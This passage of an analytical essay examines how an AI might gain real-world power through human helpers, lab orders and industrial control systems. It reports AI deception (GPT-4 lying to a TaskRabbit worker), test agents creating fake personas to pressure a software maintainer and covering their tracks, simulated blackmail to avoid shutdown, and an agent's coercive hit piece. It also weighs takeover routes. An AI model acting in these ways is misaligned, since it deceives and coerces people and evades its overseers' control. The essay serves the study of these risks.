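The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. When people from the donation experiment received a new £1, the earlier conversation no longer made a detectable difference to what they gave.

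An AI may need to convince somebody for only ten minutes to get them to open a door, but a person who guards a building for it has to stay convinced through arguments at home, news reports and perhaps a police interview. The AI could talk to its guard every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or even strengthen the persuasive effect, which is the most important question to test here.

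### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a helper dates from 2023, when ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, examined GPT-4 before its release. Human testers did much of what popular retellings usually attribute to GPT-4, according to the log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. In those retellings, GPT-4 hires a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit and lies to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

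The testers told the model to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves such puzzles for a fee. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and was forgiving about unclear commands.

The worker opened the account within minutes. The login page then showed another CAPTCHA, and the model decided to delegate it to another instance of itself, which couldn't have seen the puzzle either. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to him. After the first puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle and got five stars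 and a 10 percent tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test.

Nobody suggested the lie, though giving the model a false name hinted that it didn't need to be honest. It is unclear whether the lie was necessary. The worker had opened an account for a stranger and solved one puzzle without asking for a reason, so he might have solved the next one even if he had known an AI was asking. The test is decent evidence that a weak excuse satisfies someone with little at stake, but it gives little reason to think GPT-4 could have run the project, since the model failed to log in even when a person suggested the next step.

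### The software maintainer who refused

By 2026 agents were deceiving people with much less help. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

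In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which required a human maintainer's approval. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files directly to other people, hoping they would run them. According to the threat-intelligence firm Red Sky Alliance, the agent kept trying for 34 hours, and the project's only connection to the test was a keyword in its name.

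The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found out when its security team noticed data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and it shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it thinks only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't say when the agent understood that the people were real, but a maintainer facing several fake colleagues has the same problem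 even if the agent behind them thinks it's in a game. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AISI itself, since it declined interviews with Scientific American and METR's planned outside review was still being scoped when AISI published.

Humans have done something similar with far more patience. From 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, while other accounts, probably false, complained about the overworked maintainer until he shared control. Malicious code reached two releases in 2024 before an engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long. Jia Tan succeeded where AISI's agent failed mostly because of the two years of helpful work beforehand.

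An AI could cheaply do two years of helpful programming if it could run undisturbed for that long. AISI's agents had three days, but one left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a false identity can outlast the agent that created it.

### Attachment to a chatbot

When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users demanded it back that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that GPT-4o had only been flattering people by reflex, and they ask what a smart AI could achieve if it tried to raise an army of supporters.

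The users did change OpenAI's decision, but they were asking it to keep selling a product it still owned, and it lost little by agreeing. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again despite new protests, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That was probably several hundred thousand people. Their attachment kept the model available for six more months but didn't give anyone outside OpenAI control of the servers.

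Attachment can accompany much more serious acts. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail. In December 2021, Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created in the app Replika, that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this very wise and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook's paper places the arrest at Buckingham Palace). Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime.

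Chail was mentally ill, though, and Sarai agreed with a plan he had come up with himself. An AI with its own purposes would have to give a new goal to a user who was attached to it, and keep them attached when it asked for something they disliked. Companion apps at least make the first stage easy, because users tell them about their families, fears and money without being asked.

### Blackmail in simulations and pressure in public

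In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude handled email for a fictional company. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair. Anthropic tried various scenarios on 16 models from several developers and found that models from every developer sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful acts. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use at the time, according to its description of the test reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

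The researchers made blackmail easier by putting the executive's secret and his deadline for shutting down the AI in the same inbox. Outside a simulation, an AI would have to find a secret that the right person badly wanted to keep, and that person would have to believe that the AI could publish it even after being shut down. The threat would also have to work for as long as the AI wanted to keep running, and someone in the executive's position could end it at any time by confessing to his wife and calling the IT department.

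Later Claude models mostly don't blackmail anyone in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When the models had tools and faced a dilemma, they acted on what they had learned from other text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only cut its average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3 percent.

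A model can do well on the blackmail test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers, again in simulations. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was misleading his investors. It wrote to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. The researchers deliberately looked for scenarios that would go wrong, so these runs show what the models can do but not how often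 they would do it in ordinary use.

An agent has also put pressure on a real person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him as prejudiced (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

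Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours into that period. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, although an agent carrying out its owner's order would have worked the same hours. According to Shambaugh's next post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, the owner then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An AI hiding from its developer would have good reason to do the same.

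The pressure didn't work. Shambaugh kept the change out and told the public about the attempt. Any threat carries a risk of exposure, because it gives the victim a reason to investigate whoever made it.

### Strangers who work for foreign states

The closest human equivalent to an AI recruiting people by text is a state doing so from abroad. By the end of 2025, the Associated Press had counted about 145 incidents of sabotage and other disruption in Europe since 2022 that Western officials blamed on Russia or its proxies. Many of the people who carried them out were untrained recruits who had answered messages on Telegram, often for money.

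Recruiters tend to start people on minor tasks. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 people of working for a Russian network. The network first gave its recruits jobs such as putting up posters, then had them place cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. Prosecutors said the group was also preparing to derail a train, but it never did. In May 2024 a teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius for a promised €10,000 and an old BMW.

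That March, Dylan Earl, a young British drug dealer in contact with Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram, had arranged for a gang to burn a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage. Earl's handler complained that the gang had moved too soon. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

More careful operations can also fail in part. In July 2024 saboteurs sent four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius through commercial couriers. Three caught fire, in Germany, Poland and Britain, but the fourth did not. Lithuanian prosecutors later named 15 suspects.

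These cases show that a handler in another country can use text messages to get strangers to commit serious crimes, and that police often catch the strangers quickly when the crime is arson. They don't give a success rate, because nobody outside the Russian services knows how many people ignored the message, took an advance and vanished, or failed without anyone noticing.

North Korea's helpers have lasted longer by doing more routine work. The country places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and it needs local people to receive the company laptops and keep them connected. In 2020, someone approached Christina Chapman of Arizona on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a business. Over about three years, she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies, using 68 stolen identities and bringing in more than $17 million. In June 2025,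 US authorities announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" like hers in 16 states. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison the next month.

Chapman's case is the more worrying one for this route, because an AI without a body would need someone to host computers and pass identity checks, as she did. In effect, she worked under her clients' direction for years. But those clients were backed by a government. When police arrest a helper in Arizona or London, the handlers in Pyongyang or Moscow stay free and can recruit another. An AI might not be able to try again if the same police could reach its servers.

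### Loyal followers and people who don't know

James Fodor, a critic of AI takeover scenarios, doubts that recruiting people this way could grow into real power. He argues that leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence, speaking and record of success, and he finds it unclear how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same conviction. The AI could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. It could also pay or threaten people, but successful leaders haven't relied mainly on either, and a government can freeze the money. Fodor also asks how an AI would learn to manipulate people.

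The last point now looks weak. One reader replied that AI systems would learn it by reading the internet and talking to millions of people, which is roughly what the systems that beat the debaters had done. The point about loyalty has held up better, because a shift of 13 points that shrinks to 2 within a year does not amount to the loyalty that kept Napoleon's soldiers marching.

The same reader cited rulers behind the throne, who often held no title and governed through loyal officials, and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The reader suggested that an AI with enough charisma could lead a group of people like Lemoine. The dependence that Fodor describes remains in both examples. The reader granted that officials sometimes stop listening, which leaves the ruler behind the throne with no power. Lemoine lost his job over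 LaMDA, but Google kept control of the chatbot.

Karnofsky imagines allies who rent servers and buy property for an AI in their own names, so that the authorities would see nothing odd. An ally who bought a building would legally own it, and could enter it and would have the right to switch off the power. An AI could spread its property among many owners to depend less on each one, but then more people would know about the arrangement.

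An AI that used only unwitting proxies wouldn't need anyone's loyalty, because people can't betray a plan they don't know about. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show, and Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges. So someone can commit even a murder without knowing it. But the North Koreans behind the plot had rehearsed with the women in person and brought the poison, and several of them were at the airport that morning.

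Organizers can also hide the purpose of much larger projects from their workers. Most of the people who built and ran the Manhattan Project's plants didn't know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. The wartime government assured them that the work was legitimate, and armed guards discouraged them from trying to find out more.

But their ignorance slowed the work and created danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a team doing calculations at Los Alamos finished three problems in the nine months before he got permission to tell them what the numbers were for, and nine problems in the three months afterwards. At the Oak Ridge plant, people who didn't know what enriched uranium could do were storing it in dangerous amounts. Klaus Fuchs and others who did know the secret passed it to the Soviet Union anyway.

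Splitting a project into harmless pieces gets harder once something goes wrong. Strangers can buy a pump and deliver it to a warehouse without learning much, but whoever connects it has to notice if it's the wrong model and ask what it's supposed to do. An AI could keep the whole plan in software and tell no human, but then nobody who knows the plan can inspect the fault in person, as a member of a human conspiracy could. The AI has to explain enough for the worker to fix the fault, or leave it unfixed. People also can't unknowingly defend a site against the police for long, because the police will tell them whose site it is.

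### How quickly a secret leaks

A plan that needs continuing work will therefore probably need some people who know about it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each knowing helper has a 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing the plan, whether through guilt, carelessness, a quarrel or an arrest. With 100 helpers over three years, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100 \times 3} = 1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 78\%.$$

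The plan will probably be exposed even if each helper has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it secret in any given year. The same formula gives these results for other groups over three years.

| Yearly chance that one helper exposes the plan | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

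Multiplying the chances together assumes that one helper is no more likely to talk if another does. But real helpers share causes of exposure, since they may use the same app, read the same alarming news story or know one another. If each person's risk stays at 0.5 percent a year but exposures come in clusters, there are more years in which nobody talks. In the extreme case where all 100 helpers talk or none does, the three-year risk is only 1.5 percent, the same as for one person. This lower risk is of little benefit to an AI, because it would lose every helper at once if they talked. Contact between helpers may also raise each person's risk, since police who arrest one of them can search a phone and find the rest.

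The formula also assumes that the same 100 people stay for three years. If half of them left each year and the AI replaced them, those who left would still know the secret. The number of people who could reveal it would grow from 100 to 150 to 200, and the chance of exposure would rise to about 90 percent.

The 0.5 percent figure is the weakest part. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated how long large conspiracies could last. He took his lowest leak rate from the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed. That rate was about four in a million per person per year, which would give 100 helpers about a 0.1 percent risk of a leak over three years. But Grimes counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 employees as knowing the secret. If only one in a hundred did, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher and the risk would be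 about 12 percent. The agency had also vetted its staff, and most of them presumably thought their work was lawful.

Strangers who commit crimes for an anonymous contact on Telegram are probably much less reliable than that. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent is far too low for arson, given how soon the police found Earl, but it may be about right for someone keeping laptops plugged in at home. An AI trying to stay hidden would therefore do better with a few people doing inconspicuous work than with a large organisation, and this limits how much it could build.

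Unwitting helpers also add some risk. They can't reveal the plan, but they can mention a strange job to a friend or post a photo of it, and an investigator may collect several such stories. But exposure doesn't always end a scheme. North Korea kept placing workers after American prosecutors publicly described its methods, because the people running the scheme were out of the prosecutors' reach.

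## Ordering from commercial laboratories

A plan that needed only one helper for one afternoon would avoid most of the risk of leaks. Eliezer Yudkowsky has described such a plan for years. In it, an AI designs molecules, orders them from a company that supplies researchers, and gets somebody to mix them. The mixture forms microscopic machinery that builds whatever the AI needs next.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest channel for influencing the world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with a version of the plan in which the machinery goes on to build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's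 bodies and kill everyone at once.

The *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* divides an older version of the plan into five steps.

| Step | What exists in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Design molecules on a computer that will work together | Software predicts the shapes of many proteins and helps to design new ones, but nobody has designed a set that forms a factory |
| Order them from a supplier | Companies make DNA and proteins to order and ship them |
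| Find a person to receive and mix them | People do jobs like this for pay, whether or not they know who is asking |
| The mixture forms a crude machine that follows outside instructions, perhaps sound from a speaker | Nothing like it |
| The machine builds better machines, which build better ones still | Nothing like it |

Ordering and mixing are ordinary commerce. Nearly all the power in the plan comes from what happens in the beaker afterwards.

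If the plan worked, an AI could go from a single physical effect, the mixing of a vial, to productive capacity and then durable control without needing a factory or an army, possibly before anybody noticed. Most of the obstacles that slow down hired people and construction projects would hardly matter. If the plan can't work, an AI probably needs years of visible building, during which people could stop it.

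Yudkowsky calls the plan a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because he expects it to think of something better. Blocking this plan therefore wouldn't reassure him. But the plan is a lower bound only if it would work, so its feasibility still matters.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares later suggested more loosely that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". This version is easier to believe than the original, because the assistants could repeat an experiment that fails. It is also harder to test, because the piece doesn't specify what they would make. The plan would be somewhat slower and less secret, since people in a laboratory have colleagues and suppliers, and can see what they are growing.

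### Machines that build machines

Living cells show that molecules can follow instructions and build things. Every cell contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and string amino acids together into proteins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, treats the ribosome as a simple assembler. In bacteria, it adds 15 to 40 amino acids per second and gets about one in 2,000 wrong. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats organisms as marvels of engineering that hint at what a smarter designer could achieve.

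At that error rate, a protein of 500 amino acids has a 78 percent chance (0.9995⁵⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes. A cell can tolerate the mistakes because it breaks down many faulty proteins and makes more. The ribosome also can't copy itself. About two thirds of a bacterial ribosome is RNA, which other molecules make, and the ribosome needs a constant supply of energy and parts. Marblestone and Reinhardt warn in *Molecular 3D printer Parts and Systems Brainstorm* that anyone who wants to build an artificial ribosome must also think about the systems around it. The natural precedent for a self-copying machine is therefore a whole cell, which is far more complicated than a ribosome.

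The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers" that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to build hard materials such as diamond, which cells don't make. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, argued in 2001 that this was impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying it would take "magic fingers". The introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, printed in the chemists' magazine C&EN in December 2003, names his two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler's tools are also made of atoms, so the tools needed to control a reaction wouldn't all fit into the tiny space where it happens. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved would bond to the tool and stay there.

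In an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, Drexler replied that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them too. Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work dry and position molecules mechanically. Smalley didn't believe that pushing two molecules together was enough to make them react as desired.

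Yudkowsky's plan needs both kinds of chemistry. The first machine in the beaker is wet and made of proteins, which Smalley's objections don't rule out. That machine or its descendants would then have to build the first diamondoid machines, which Smalley thought impossible. Nobody has shown how protein machines could lead to diamondoid ones.

Drexler's supporters can fairly say that nobody has refuted him either. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that no critic had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. But a design may not work even if nobody has found a flaw in it. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could confidently predict how well such systems would perform. It recommended funding experiments, according to the encyclopaedia article *Molecular assembler*.

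Experiments have progressed slowly. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and to put one back, using only mechanical force. This is evidence against the claim that a tool can never let go of an atom. But the tool was a large instrument operated by physicists, and it moved one atom at a time. A machine that copies itself would have to make billions of such moves and correct its own errors. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, estimates that general manufacturing at the atomic scale is at least decades away. It is not a strong authority on the subject, and a superintelligence might speed up progress, but only if the main obstacle is a lack of ideas.

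### How many rounds of experiment

James Fodor doubts that ideas are the main thing missing for a new weapon or technology, which in his view also takes precision equipment, particular raw materials, repeated testing and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. He notes that the F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. He therefore expects even an AI to need years to develop a working nanofactory, and he doubts that people hired online could build one from nothing in a few months. He thinks similar obstacles apply to biological weapons, because an AI would have to acquire knowledge that doesn't exist yet and test the result.

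The F-35 is not a very good comparison, since several countries and three branches of the US armed forces wanted different things from it. Work in biology can also move much faster. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, though regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Much of that time went into showing that the vaccine was safe, which a hostile AI could skip. But the trials also had to show that the vaccine worked, and Fodor points out that an AI would want its weapon to work the first time.

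The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Suppose a project takes a human team ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for deliveries, reactions and measurements. With thinking 10,000 times faster, the project takes

$$\frac{9 \text{ years}}{10{,}000} + 1 \text{ year} \approx 1 \text{ year and } 8 \text{ hours}.$$

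The project would be ten times faster, not 10,000 times. The AI could also shorten the waiting by choosing more informative experiments and running many at once, but it can't use a round's results before they arrive. The MIRI request mentions laboratories that boasted of delivering within 72 hours. At three days a round, five rounds take 15 days and 100 rounds take 300 days, not counting the time for the experiments themselves. Each round also requires another order, which somebody might question.

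So the disagreement is largely about how many rounds must happen one after another. Yudkowsky expects few, arguing in the same MIRI essay that much smarter minds could learn from much less evidence than people need. He also accepts that an AI couldn't learn nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, and so would have to apply what it had learned on other problems. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that some physical tests would be necessary, but says they probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much.

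Fodor thinks that shortages of data and computing power would limit what an AI could simulate. He rejects the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go within about a day by playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn that way because the rules of Go are completely known, but an AI scientist couldn't discover how nature behaves by the same method.

The proponents' best reply is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, on fairly ordinary hardware. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out these shapes without planet-sized computers. They were wrong about the computing power, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computation can never do.

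AlphaFold is weaker evidence than it may seem that an AI could do without experiments. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) points out that AlphaFold was trained on known protein shapes, which took decades of laborious laboratory work to determine. The review adds that models of how proteins move and interact may need a lot more data. Proteins that assemble themselves into a machine depend on those movements and interactions, and there is no dataset of working nanofactories to train on. An AI could instead try to calculate everything from the laws of physics, but exact calculations need so much more computing power with each added atom that chemists use approximations for all but very small molecules. They check those approximations by experiment.

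### Novices in a real laboratory

The AI's helper might also fail to do what the AI asks. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't get fully from written instructions. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which beginners learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. An AI that relied on a beginner would have to make up for the missing training by sending messages.

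*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well AI could help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. The tasks modelled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

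Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the trial for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent. The virologists among them were furthest off, at 40 percent. They had some reason for optimism, because OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on the trial by METR (2026).

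The groups differed by one person, which is almost no evidence of whether AI helped or hurt. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from cutting success by a quarter to more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses only some confidence that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the data support.

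The AI group did get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that beginners needed to see the work done, though it isn't the whole explanation.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned the task correctly on the computer, of whom 12 (21 percent) then succeeded by hand. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate to 41 percent. Those 29 may have been more able in general. Still, 17 of them failed with a plan that could have worked, so both poor advice and lack of skill contributed to the group's failures.

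Better models can avoid giving bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on tasks done entirely at a computer. It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work. According to Parry and colleagues, forecasters who knew the 2025 results predicted a success rate of 7 percent if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11 percent in 2030. The forecasters' record on the first trial is a reason to treat these predictions with caution.

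Staff with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. METR stresses that the trial covered only novices, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

The trial also doesn't quite match either version of the takeover argument. The participants decided what to ask, whereas an AI with its own plan would direct its helper, perhaps while watching through a camera. They also received a laboratory and materials, which an AI would have to obtain. But Yudkowsky's helper only has to mix some vials, which is far easier than the trial's task of keeping cells alive for weeks. The trial is therefore better evidence about assistants in a biolab than about Yudkowsky's scenario, where the unsolved problem is what to put in the beaker.

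### Skilled staff and robots for hire

Instead of teaching a beginner, an AI with money could hire a contract laboratory, where trained people run experiments for customers. Cloud laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet for robots and staff to carry out. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that use automated laboratories in a loop, proposing a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, and using the result to choose the next one.

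Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built an AI system that forms hypotheses about how brewer's yeast cells work and uses robots to test them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the system produced 1,933 hypotheses and tested a selection by growing yeast under chemical stress. The system found that one amino acid derivative partly protected the cells from an acid. People still did some of the physical work and decided what the system could investigate.

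Automated chemistry has similar limits. Zhu and Cai describe ChemCrow, a language model with 18 chemistry tools. It planned and carried out selected syntheses, but within a procedure that experts had designed. They also discuss A-Lab, which combines robots and machine learning to make inorganic materials. In January 2026 its developers corrected their earlier claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. An AI trying to build something nobody has seen before would have the same trouble knowing what it had made, and nobody outside would be there to correct it.

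Knowing the science doesn't make an AI good at running a laboratory. Zhu and Cai report that in tests with an atomic-force microscope, which feels surfaces with a fine tip, models' answers to questions about the field didn't reliably predict their practical competence. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. Giving the agents a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. Agents earned marks for doing what the original laboratory did, so they could lose marks for a different but equally good idea.

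Ordinary experiments also produce messier evidence than textbooks show. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test based on routine data because charts chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of failed experiments and unclear images. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab experiments.

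These laboratories already give AI systems labour they can direct, and better models will probably direct it better. But Zhu and Cai note that a highly integrated laboratory may still do only a narrow range of physical work. Robots that move liquids and grow yeast can't repair the building or make replacement robots. The laboratory's owner can also stop the work by closing an account.

### Checks on orders, and what biology alone could achieve

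Many companies that make DNA check who is ordering and compare the order with records of dangerous organisms and toxins, though practice varies between companies and countries. Staff can question, refuse or report a suspicious order. To pass these checks, an AI would need a believable customer with a suitable address, and it would leave records behind. A plan with many rounds of experiments would expose that customer to the checks repeatedly.

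An AI might instead use a laboratory to cause harm, which wouldn't require any self-building machinery. These checks are mainly meant to prevent biological attacks, which are a serious danger whether a person or an AI is behind them. But an attack that killed the people who run power stations and make computer chips would also threaten the AI. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, disputes both the nanofactory and the idea that an AI could soon manage without human infrastructure. To survive such an attack without the nanofactory, an AI would need machines that could already do those people's jobs.

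## From a breached network to moving machinery

Computers already control many machines much bigger than a laboratory robot, including pumps, power stations and assembly lines. An AI that could send commands to these machines wouldn't have to hire anyone or build anything, at least at first.

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. An attack on office IT usually results in stolen or encrypted data. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that OT also controls things like pipeline pressure, the state of a circuit breaker and a generator's output.

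### How a command reaches a machine

At a pumping station in a town's water system, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump, reads the sensor many times a second and follows an engineer's program to start or stop the motor, whether or not anyone is watching.

In a control room some distance away, supervisory software called SCADA collects readings from many controllers and shows them on the operators' screens. Operators can use the same screens to send commands, such as a new target level for the tank. Engineers use separate workstations to change the controllers' programs.

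The water company also has an office network for email, bills and maintenance records. The office needs data from the plant, such as how much water it pumped last month, so many companies connect the two networks through a gateway. An intruder who gets into an office computer, perhaps through a careless employee, will look for that connection.

Several barriers may stand between a breached office network and the plant's machinery. Firewalls restrict which computers can exchange messages, and designers often put an intermediate zone between the office and plant networks so that neither can reach the other directly. Some companies install hardware that lets data out of the plant but nothing in. Other protections don't depend on the network. A motor can have a local-control setting that blocks remote commands, and a mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of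 what the software is doing.

Some plants once relied on an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* notes that "smart manufacturing" is removing such barriers, because owners want to get data from their machines and adjust them remotely.

### Entering, commanding and choosing the result

News reports often use "hacked" for three achievements that differ a lot in difficulty.

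| Achievement | What an intruder needs | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering the network | A working login or a flaw in a connected computer | That computer may have no route to any controller |
| Sending a command | A connection to the right controller and a message that it accepts | The equipment may be under local control, or the controller's program may overrule the command |
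| Causing a chosen physical result | Process knowledge, an understanding of how this particular plant behaves | Stored water, a backup pump or an alert operator may cancel the effect |

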